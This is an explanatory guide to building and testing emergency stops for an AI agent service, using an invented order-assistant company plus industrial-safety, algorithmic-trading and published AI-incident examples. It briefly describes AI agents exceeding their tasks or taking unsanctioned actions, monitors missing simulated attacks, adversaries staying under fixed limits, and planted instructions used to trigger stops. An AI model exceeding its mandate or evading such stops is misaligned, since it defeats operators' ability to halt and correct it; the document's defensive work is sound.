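**Ongoing damage.** On 8 December, the agent is emailing customers about 12 times a minute. Taking two minutes to find the right machine and request a checkpoint could mean 24 more emails, so the engineer deletes the worker at once and loses its memory and temporary files. The prompts, outputs and tool calls are already on the collector, and the queue and the mail service's records remain. A disk snapshot taken soon afterwards may still contain traces of the deleted files. If the company had a tested command that paused the worker just as quickly, the engineer could use it instead and keep the memory too.

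**No ongoing damage.** On a Sunday, a routine check finds that one machine holds model files with the wrong digest. The worker has had no tasks since Friday, and the receiving systems show no calls. A backdoor could still become active with the next task, so the engineer first saves the connection list, quarantines the service, revokes its credentials and confirms that these steps worked. The team then has 30 minutes to collect evidence:

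1. Relabel the worker and the affected replica so that both survive when the engineer sets the replica counts to zero.
2. Checkpoint the worker, which is small, and then the replica, with the time limit raised to ten minutes. Here the GPU copy is worth having, because the loaded weights may differ from the files.
3. Copy the queue and the agent's memory, and take a snapshot of the disk with the altered files.
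4. Hash everything, move it to the evidence storage, check the copies and delete the two Pods.

If the firewall records an attempted connection from either Pod during this time, the engineer deletes both Pods immediately, even if the checkpoint is unfinished.

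## In what order should the steps run, and how fast?

Stop time has four parts: a person or a system detects the harm, a person or a rule decides to stop, the commands run, and a check confirms that they worked. In the example deployment, the worker starts mailing the wrong customers. The company takes four minutes to detect this, six to decide to stop and two to run the commands. At 20 calls a minute, the worker makes 240 calls in those 12 minutes.

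Verification also counts towards stop time, but the worker makes more calls during it only if the stop failed. If a three-minute check finds the worker still running and the engineer needs two minutes to repeat the commands, the worker makes another 100 calls in those five minutes.

| Case | Detect | Decide | Execute | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 min | 6 min | 2 min | 240 |
| Commands take effect instantly | 4 min | 6 min | 0 min | 200 |
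| Decision takes 30 minutes | 4 min | 30 min | 2 min | 720 |
| Thief uses a copied token for 60 minutes after the stop | 4 min | 6 min | 2 min | 240 by the worker, 1,200 by the thief |

Perfect software would prevent only 40 calls, while a slow decision triples the total. The last row covers the case where the thief copied the order system's signed token just after it was issued, can reach that system and makes calls at the worker's pace. The worker stops after 12 minutes as before, but calls under its identity continue for 72 minutes. Any estimate of stop time therefore has to include the exposure formula for credentials.

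### A time limit from industrial safety

Process plants use a measure called process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The two main safety standards require automatic protection to respond within that period, according to *SIF Response Time Calculations* (2026), an IET webinar for engineers.

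Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time by dividing the remaining margin by the speed at which the plant uses it up:

*process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change*

Akintoye and Harrow helped design a chemical plant where an alarm sounds when the gas leaving a compressor reaches 80°C. The design limit is 120°C, so if the temperature rose by 4°C a minute, the operators would have ten minutes to act. Akintoye and Harrow checked such estimates with a simulation, because real temperatures and pressures rarely change at a steady rate.

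Akintoye and Harrow simulated three scenarios, and in all of them the plant would have reached its limit well before a person could be expected to respond. Industry guidance recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect a problem, understand it, decide and act. They therefore concluded that an alarm alone would not protect the plant effectively in these cases. The figure may not apply to software engineers, who are not control-room operators, but two minutes is probably too short for an engineer to wake up and diagnose a fault.

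The formula measures time from the alarm, while the standard definition measures it from the failure. Like the formula, *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) measures from when the protection triggers, because nobody may know when the failure began. For an AI service, this would leave out detection, during which the example worker makes 80 calls. The company should measure from the first harmful action, even if it can identify that action only afterwards.

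Dearden adds up the response times of the sensor, the logic and the final device, such as a valve, and requires the sum to stay within the limit even after years of wear. A common rule of thumb is to keep half the available time in reserve. Dearden considers this somewhat arbitrary and notes that, over ten years, it allows the response to slow by 10% of its original time every year, which he calls disconcertingly high. A stop path slows down for less predictable reasons, for example when the only colleague with the right permissions leaves or the service gains a second cluster. Half is a sensible reserve to start with, and the company can adjust it once exercises show how much the times vary.

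### A target for the example deployment

The same division gives the company its own limit:

*time available = tolerable number of harmful actions ÷ actions per minute*

On 8 December, the worker's 20 calls a minute consisted of about 12 mails, five order changes and three customer look-ups. The company might set these limits:

| Action | Rate | What the company can tolerate | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
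| Mail to customers | 12 a minute | 60 wrong mails, if staff can phone the recipients within a day | 5 min |
| Order changes | 5 a minute | 100 wrong changes, if staff can reverse them in an afternoon | 20 min |
| Customer look-ups | 3 a minute | 90 needless look-ups, if the data stays inside the company | 30 min |

The target response time depends on mail, which has the shortest limit. Detection, decision and execution together must take less than five minutes, or two and a half if the company keeps half of that time in reserve. The 12-minute response described above is far too slow, with 144 wrong mails sent.

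Besides speeding up the response, the company can slow down the harm. If two mails a minute are enough for normal work, a cap at that rate extends the time limit from five minutes to 30. Alternatively, the small program that forwards the worker's mail could hold every message for ten minutes. If the response took 12 minutes and included deleting the held messages, only 24 wrong mails would go out. Staff would have to accept that ordinary mail arrives ten minutes late.

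The calculation assumes that each action does about the same harm. Look-ups can break this assumption, because a single database query might return every customer's record. For look-ups, the company should therefore count records rather than queries and cap how many records a query can return. If even one wrong action would be intolerable, such as a payment large enough to ruin the company, no stop is fast enough, so a person has to approve it beforehand.

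How fast the stop must work depends on what the service can do. An agent that can only read public documents might reasonably run for another hour while somebody investigates, but one that trades shares could exceed its limit in less than a second.

### Immediate and controlled stops

*Stop Categories*, by the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, describes the three kinds of stop that machine builders distinguish. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

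An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, according to an extract from the European standard in *Emergency stop considerations*, part of motor manufacturer JVL's manual. It must also override every other function in every operating mode.

For the example worker, the equivalent of a category 0 stop is closing its network access and deleting it with a one-second grace period. A category 1 stop would give the worker a fixed time, perhaps five seconds, to finish its current tool call, then run the same commands whether or not it had finished. Pausing the worker while its credentials and connections remain valid resembles category 2. The company should follow the machine rule and not accept this as a complete emergency stop, because the worker could resume by mistake and a thief could still use its credentials.

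A controlled stop makes sense if an interruption would do more damage than a few more seconds of work. For example, an agent that moves records between databases might have deleted the originals but not yet written all the copies. The order assistant can at worst leave an order half-written, so the immediate stop is the better default.

An emergency stop has to override other functions. Here, the stop program has to disable Argo CD and KEDA as part of the sequence, because they can undo a stop within seconds.

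### The sequence

For a stop of the whole service, the stop machine can run the steps in this order:

1. **Send a notice and save the connection list.** A prepared message goes to the owner and the staff as the first command goes out. The program also switches off Argo CD's automated sync.
2. **Cut egress, then ingress.** This ends the worker's access to its tools and also contains any sub-agent or script in the service's namespace that the engineer does not know about.
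3. **Revoke the credentials in parallel.** The program withdraws the renewal rights first.
4. **Capture what is cheap.** Relabelling a Pod takes seconds, but a long memory copy has to wait until a check confirms that the network is closed.
5. **Stop the computation.** This ends any remaining damage to local files.
6. **Block the model digest.** With every replica count at zero and the scheduled jobs suspended, nothing should load the model in the next few minutes, so this can come late. It has to happen before anybody restarts the service.
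7. **Verify every step, and send the next notice.**

If the network cut takes effect 15 seconds into execution, the worker makes five calls during that phase instead of 40. Its total falls from 240 to 205 calls, even though the sequence still takes two minutes.

Revocation should run at the same time as the network cut, because some credentials take minutes to stop working. Even after the redesign of the example's credentials, a copied signed token can work for five minutes. The network cut therefore has to leave open the connection that the lending software uses to delete the database login.

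Deleting the worker before cutting the network can be faster, but it reaches only the programs the engineer knows about, and it destroys their memory. Deleting a Pod on a healthy machine is quick, whereas a network policy can take effect late, without confirmation, and leave old connections open. The example company can get most of the advantages of both by cutting the network first and setting a short deadline. If the mail service's log still shows calls ten seconds after the cut, or if nobody can see that log, the program deletes the worker without capturing anything, as the engineer did on 8 December.

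### How the four situations change the order

When an agent exceeds its task and no attacker is involved, the company can use a shorter sequence. It closes the worker's network access and stops the worker, while the replicas keep answering text questions. The company needs to block the model digest only if the investigation points to the model, and to cancel the permanent API key only if someone could have copied it. Suspending the worker's permissions is still a useful second barrier.

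If a credential is stolen, the engineer should revoke it first, because closing the company's network would interrupt the staff's work without affecting a thief elsewhere. The engineer should then investigate how the credential leaked. It may have leaked from the server, so the engineer should also quarantine the server until the source is known.

If the model has been tampered with, the digest block comes earlier in the sequence, because any restart may load the altered files again. If the agent is active, cutting egress still comes first, and the digest block follows immediately. If the service is idle, the engineer can quarantine it and block the digest before collecting evidence.

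An attacker who controls the server can react to each step. If the engineer cancels one credential and then spends five minutes on the next, the attacker has five minutes to use the rest or create new ones. So the stop machine should cut the network at the firewall outside the cluster and revoke the credentials at the same moment.

The company should also lift these measures later than it would after a simple fault. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat puts the operator back where it started. He writes about national or global catastrophes in which an AI system escapes human control, but the warning applies equally to a program that an attacker has left on one server.

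### Human and automatic triggers

Since the July incident, OpenAI has aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. Staff paged about a severe alert then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The default is the useful part of this rule because doubt now leads to a pause. The time limits would be too long for the example company, whose worker would make 1,200 calls if both periods ran to the end. The company could keep the default and give its engineer a much shorter deadline.

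OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe cases, with no person involved in the decision. The company told two members of Congress on 2 September that its engineers were still building these (The Next Web, 2026).

An automatic trigger works at three in the morning and doesn't depend on a person who may hesitate for fear of blame. It may also be the only option if an incident moves faster than people can decide, which Gruetzemacher considers possible for some losses of control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that operators can quickly reset, like the trading halts on stock markets. Against an AI system that works to defeat its operators, he prefers deliberate, authorised escalation. Any adversary, human or AI, who learns a fixed limit can stay below it, for example by sending nine emails a minute when the limit is ten.

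An automatic stop also fails if its detector misses the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system missed half of the attacks in all ten runs, and it caught only eight of the 40 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the result may not predict performance on ordinary faults. It is still a good reason to let staff trigger the stop when no alarm has sounded.

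Even a low error rate can produce too many false alarms. The example worker makes 28,800 calls a day. If a check wrongly flagged one call in 10,000 and each flag stopped the service, the service would stop needlessly almost three times a day, and staff would soon switch the check off.

Letting a detector trigger an immediate stop is the cheaper choice when the estimated probability of a real incident exceeds *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the cost of a needless stop and *H* is the cost of the harm that an immediate stop would prevent. In the six minutes that a person takes to decide, the worker sends 72 wrong mails. Each costs €20 to correct, so *H* is €1,440.

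| Automatic stop | Cost if needless | Stop if the probability of a real incident exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold outgoing mail | €50 | 3% |
| Stop the whole service | €2,000 | 58% |

The costs are invented, and the comparison assumes that all the harm comes through mail. It still shows why a weak signal can justify holding mail but not halting everything.

Attackers can also trigger an automatic stop on purpose. A competitor who guessed the rule could send the company many orders with planted instructions that make the agent's replies exceed the limit and halt the service. If the automatic stop is broad, this could close the business for an afternoon. An attacker might also cause repeated false alarms to prepare for a real attack, so that staff start to ignore the alert or raise the limit.

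These objections are much weaker against a narrow automatic stop followed by a human decision on a broader one. In the example, the mail-forwarding program could hold all mail as soon as it receives more than ten messages in a minute for customers without an open order. At 12 wrong mails a minute, the hold would begin within the first minute, after about ten had gone out. The program would then page the engineer, who has until the 20-minute limit on order changes to stop the worker. If half of that time is kept in reserve, the stop machine stops the worker automatically after ten minutes unless the engineer has established that the alarm was false.

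The mail hold should be easy to undo, or people will resist having it. Although a restart needs approval from two people, one engineer could release the mail without a second approver after establishing that the alarm was false. If there is a second hold on the same day, two people should have to approve the release, because somebody may be testing the limit.

### Published times

The few published figures measure different things, and only one of those below is a measured time from an incident:

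| Figure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours 34 minutes, OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | From the alert until staff began stopping the test runs | Measured, reported by the company itself |
| 30 minutes, then another 30, OpenAI | Notification, then the decision after a page | Internal goals |
| At least 20 to 30 minutes, guidance cited by Akintoye and Harrow | A plant operator's response to a safety alarm | Recommendation to designers |
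| "Immediately", the NCSC | Halting an agent's activity | Recommendation without a number |
| Milliseconds, NVIDIA's Sentry | Quarantining an agent | Vendor claim |

The NCSC's word is hard to test, but a security executive quoted by Professional Security interprets it practically to mean that someone must be able to stop the agent "without a meeting". The example company meets that condition by letting the on-call engineer act alone.

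*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim about the speed of a design that quarantines agents from separate hardware. Other vendors make promises about what they can stop rather than how fast. According to Axios, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A buyer should ask for a measured time from the first harmful action to the stop. If the example company bought a quarantine that worked in milliseconds and changed nothing else, its worker would still make 200 calls.

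## How do you find out whether the stop path works?

The example company now has a stop program, a printed list of phone numbers and a target of two and a half minutes for stopping wrong mail, but nobody has tried any of it yet.

A written plan can become outdated as the service changes. The emergency account's permission on the file storage may have expired. Somebody may have renamed the worker, so the stop command finds nothing to delete and ends without an error. The worker may have gained a fifth tool whose credential is missing from the inventory. Nobody uses the stop program on an ordinary day, so a fault in it can stay hidden until an emergency.

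Some firms let their documents go out of date even though they have a legal duty to check their controls every year. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the British financial regulator, covers ten firms. Most understood their obligations well, but some had outdated policies or controls without a clearly named owner, and some lists of algorithms did not show who was allowed to operate them.

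### How long a fault stays hidden

A simple calculation shows how much the interval between tests matters. Suppose that a step of the stop path breaks at random, on average λ times a year. A test every T years detects any break, and the engineers repair it at once. The step therefore works right after a test, and the chance that it still works *t* years later is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval and subtracting the result from one gives:

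*average chance of being broken = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)*

The table assumes one break every two years (λ = 0.5) and six steps that break independently of each other.

| Interval between tests | One step broken | At least one of six broken, unrelated test dates | At least one of six broken, all tested on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 21% | 76% | 68% |
| Three months | 6% | 31% | 30% |
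| One month | 2% | 12% | 12% |

These are averages. If all the steps are tested on the same day once a year, the chance that at least one is broken is close to zero just after the test and 95% just before the next one.

The break rate is an illustration, and the company should replace it with its own figure once it has run enough exercises to count the breaks. The calculation also assumes that steps break independently, but replacing the login server could break three at once. Shared causes make it somewhat less likely that at least one step is broken at a given moment, but more likely that several are broken together, in which case one barrier can't make up for another.

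The calculation also assumes that the test detects every break. If a monthly test can detect only half of them and a yearly full run detects the rest, the average chance that one step is broken rises from 2% to about 12%, so testing often doesn't make up for testing only part of the stop path.

### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, did not notice a broken stop for seven years. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the failure. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

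Knight's order router, which sent orders to the exchanges, contained a function that the company had stopped using in 2003. A counter made this function stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares. After Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005, the function could no longer stop by itself, but Knight didn't retest it.

In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without limit. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

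Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. In an exercise, staff can practice disconnecting a system before they know what caused the fault.

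Knight did review its controls, but its staff disagreed about what the written procedures required. Some thought they had to evaluate each control, while others thought it was enough to record that the control existed.

### Rules for algorithmic trading

The EU requires firms that trade with algorithms to have "kill functionality", which means that they can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities markets authority, considers this essential, particularly when an algorithm doesn't behave as expected. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets out the requirement and several tests:

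- Once a year, the firm tests whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The test must not affect the production environment, where real trading takes place.
- Once a year, the firm reviews and tests its continuity arrangements, which include shutting down an algorithm and managing the orders left open.
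- At regular intervals, the firm tests whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency outside trading hours.

The regulation doesn't apply to an order assistant, but these tests are worth copying. The example company could test its stop on a copy of the service that is handling 40 tool calls a minute and twice the usual number of staff requests. It might find that a busy cluster carries out the commands more slowly.

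There is little public evidence of how well firms' kill functions perform in these tests. In its review, the FCA praises and criticises testing procedures but gives no results for kill functions.

### What is known about AI services

Measured results from stop exercises on AI services are scarce. Surveys from 2026 mostly show how prepared people believe they are.

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour and 7% expected to need longer, but the poll did not ask them to demonstrate it.

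Two smaller pieces of evidence support this. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American bankers, in which 34% named kill-switch protocols as the area of AI risk where their bank was least prepared. The headline's 72% also includes bankers who chose the reporting of AI failures. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* reports that 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested their termination process from end to end, though Kiteworks sells security products.

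Perez used two language models to code reports of 1,213 actual cases of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. The true share could be lower, because a report may leave out a stop that happened. Where somebody could have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical.

One of the few measured stop times comes from a real emergency at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), during the July 2026 assessment in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ended all test runs and isolated the machines within one hour of an alert on 28 July. That is quick by the standards of the ISACA poll. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it took about three days to stop.

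### Levels of exercise

| Exercise | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Missing contacts, disputes about authority, steps in the wrong order | Whether any command works |
| Single-step test | Whether one step works, and how fast | Whether the steps interfere with each other |
| Full run on a copy | Interference between steps, behaviour under heavy load | Faults that exist only in production |
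| Announced run in production | Whether the real permissions and connections work | Whether staff would notice a problem and act on it |
| Unannounced run in production | Detection, decision and contact at a bad moment | How an attacker would respond to the stop |

A discussion takes an hour and needs no equipment. Somebody describes an incident, and the participants explain what they would do and whom they would call. This can show that two teams each expect the other to cancel the mail key. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests a harder version in which two serious incidents happen in the same week.

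Single-step tests suit automation. For example, a program could create a test key at the mail service every month, revoke it from the stop machine and measure how long the key keeps working. But steps that pass on their own can fail when they run together. Only a full run would reveal, for example, that the network quarantine prevents the lending software from deleting the database login.

A copy of the service lets engineers make mistakes safely, and a test there can find many faults before they matter. But the copy usually has its own accounts and permissions, so the emergency account may still work there after its permission in production has expired. The company therefore shouldn't rely on the copy alone. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant quoted by American Banker, goes further and says that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control," which is too strong given the faults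 that a test on a copy can find.

In an announced run, the on-call engineer is awake and waiting for the alarm, so the measured decision time is shorter than it would be in a real emergency. An unannounced run at 2 a.m. on a Saturday gives a more realistic figure. The head of operations and the exercise leader must know about it in advance, and everyone needs an agreed phrase that means "this is a real emergency", in case one begins during the exercise.

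Even a series of successful exercises is limited evidence that the stop path works. A stop path that fails in one emergency out of four still has about a 6% chance of passing ten exercises in a row. At two production exercises a year, the company would need five years to complete ten, and by then the service would have changed.

### A full test of the example deployment

The company announces its first test on the production system for a quiet morning. Staff switch to handling orders by hand, and the exercise leader holds the real tasks in the queue. The leader also records the current configuration, compares all the clocks and agrees on conditions for calling off the test, such as any effect on the company's other systems.

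The company replaces the worker's program with a harmless test agent that keeps the worker's name, labels and identity, so the stop program treats it like the real worker. The agent makes 20 calls a minute to a test tool outside the cluster, which only records each call's number and time. It asks the model for its next step through the gateway but makes the same call whatever the model answers. It also ignores requests to exit and keeps its connection open, because an agent that exited and closed its connection when asked would hide weaknesses in the stop. The alarm for unusual mail also monitors the test tool.

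**Copied credentials.** A tester obtains one credential of each of the four kinds the same way the worker does, along with whatever renews it. These credentials give access only to fictitious orders and customers, an empty file and a test mailbox. The tester tries the mail key and the cloud session from a phone connection. The company's firewall blocks the other two from outside, so the tester tries those from an office laptop. Just before the stop, the tester checks that every credential works.

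Once the service is down, a colleague tries to restart it by adding a task to the queue, committing a harmless change to Git and reapplying last month's configuration file. The team then watches both clusters for ten minutes.

To test whether a stopped model can be reloaded, the company approves two tiny test models beforehand. During the stop, the engineer removes one model's digest from the permitted list. A colleague then tries to load that model by tag, from a cached copy, directly on a machine, and in compressed form. All four attempts must fail, but the other model must still load, to rule out a broken registry as the cause of the failures.

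**An absent owner.** The service owner deliberately doesn't answer the phone. The engineer has to go ahead without the owner, and the paging service has to reach the deputy.

The team records the time of each event in the log of the system where it happened. Results might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | First forbidden call to the test tool |
| 10:00:30 | Alarm pages the engineer |
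| 10:02:00 | Engineer sends the first stop command |
| 10:02:12 | Test tool receives its last call |
| 10:32:30 | File storage accepts the last request made with a copied credential |
| 10:43:00 | Repeated checks confirm that everything has ended |

The company sets the pass criteria before the run, using its target for mail and the revocation times it expects after redesigning its credentials.

| Test | Pass criterion | Result | Verdict |
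|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless agent | Last call within 2 min 30 s of the first | 2 min 12 s, 45 calls | Pass |
| Copied mail key | Refused within 2 min of the first command | 1 min 40 s | Pass |
| Copied database login | Refused within 1 min | 40 s | Pass |
| Copied signed token | Refused within 5 min, with no renewal | 4 min 50 s | Pass |
| Copied cloud session | Refused within 3 min | 30 min 30 s | **Fail** |
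| Restart | No part of the service starts | The old configuration file restarted the gateway | **Fail** |
| Reload | Four refusals, and the approved model loads | As required | Pass |
| Absent owner | Engineer doesn't wait; deputy answers within 6 min | Deputy answered after 5 min 40 s | Pass |
| Evidence | The log collector has every call that the test tool received | 45 of 45 | Pass |

In this invented case, the agent made its last call after just over two minutes, but the stop time was 43 minutes because the copied cloud session kept working. The storage team had moved the worker to a new role in the autumn. The stop program denied all access to the old role, which still existed, so AWS reported success. If the tester had created a session by hand under the role named in the inventory, the test would have passed.

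The gateway came back because nothing prevented a colleague from reapplying the old file. The gateway did no harm inside the network quarantine. But if the file had also contained the network policies that the stop program deletes, reapplying it would have reopened the network. The company can add an admission rule that blocks all parts of the service until two people lift the stop.

After repairing both faults, the company repeats the failed tests. It also changes the test agent's behaviour from time to time, because otherwise the staff may build a stop path that works only against that agent.

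### Restoring service

A test can cause harm after it has ended. In October 2011, Knight Capital ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend with test data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC. Knight then added an item about test data to its checklist and changed the system involved, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

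The example company should therefore remove everything that belongs to the test before it starts anything real:

1. Delete the test agent, its tasks, the copied credentials and both test models. Search the queue, the file storage and the agent's memory for leftovers.
2. Compare the configuration with the one recorded before the test, and explain every difference.
3. Issue new credentials to replace the revoked ones, and lift the denial on the cloud role.
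4. Get the two approvals that any restart requires.
5. Restore the network permissions, and check that connections outside the normal list still fail.
6. Start the inference servers with the approved model digest, then the gateway.
7. Start the real worker with permission only to look things up. Release a few held tasks, check the results, and then allow order changes and mail.
8. Switch the deployment automation back on after correcting the configuration in Git.
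9. Check that the stop path itself is ready again: the alarm is on, the emergency accounts work, the physical keys are back in their places and the network policies carry the right label.

People easily forget the last step under time pressure. If the service runs normally after an exercise but can no longer be stopped, the exercise has left it in a worse state than before.

### Do production exercises cause outages?

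Testing the emergency stop in production deliberately interrupts the service, and a mistake can prolong the interruption. For some services this is a serious problem. Sultan Meghji, a former innovation chief at the US bank deposit insurer, told American Banker that removing an AI system from payments or fraud screening without a fallback is itself an operational incident.

But a real emergency would interrupt the same service without warning. If the company has no fallback, it is better to find out on a quiet morning with the whole team present. The company can also limit the risk by running each exercise on a copy first, then stopping a single tool in production, and finally stopping the whole service. Some trading firms in the FCA's review took a similar approach when introducing an algorithm, sending small pilot trades to the live market and examining each one closely.

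The company can estimate how many production runs are worth their cost. If each run costs €2,000, doing four a year instead of one costs an extra €6,000. When all six steps are tested on the same day, this lowers the average chance that at least one step is broken from 68% to 30%. Assuming any broken step makes a stop fail, the extra runs are worth their cost if emergencies would cause more than about €15,500 of harm in an average year when the stop failed every time. With one emergency every five years, the threshold is about €78,000 of harm per emergency. A thief with a working mail key could exceed this in four hours by sending 4,800 emails that cost €20 each to correct.

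Automated single-step tests cost much less and find many of the same faults, which weakens the case for four production runs. The example company could reasonably test single steps every month, run the full stop on a copy every three months, and run it in production twice a year, once without notice. A hospital might stop only one tool at a time in production and do the full run only on the copy.

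### Changes that call for a new test

Breaks don't really occur at random, as the calculation assumes. Many follow a change to the service, so the company shouldn't wait for the next date in the calendar. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, lists changes after which trading firms should consider retesting. They include changes to kill switch logic, alert triggers, outside suppliers and the range of markets where an algorithm trades. For the example deployment, a similar list could look like this:

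| Change | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
| New tool, or wider permissions for an existing one | Revocation of its credential, and the network cut |
| Renamed program, role or account | Every stop command that uses the name |
| New model, adapter or compressed copy | The attempted reload |
| New version of Kubernetes or the network plug-in | Stopping the agent, and the network cut with a connection already open |
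| New cluster or standby copy | Full run on a copy, then in production |
| New mail provider or login server | Revocation, and the emergency contact |
| Departure of an engineer, owner or deputy | The paging list, the accounts and the physical keys |
| Changed alarm limits or stop program | Full run on a copy |

ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Regular tests should therefore continue even when no single change seems important enough to require one. It also helps to require the person who approves a change to name the stop test it affects. In the invented exercise, this requirement would have led the storage team to the old role months earlier.
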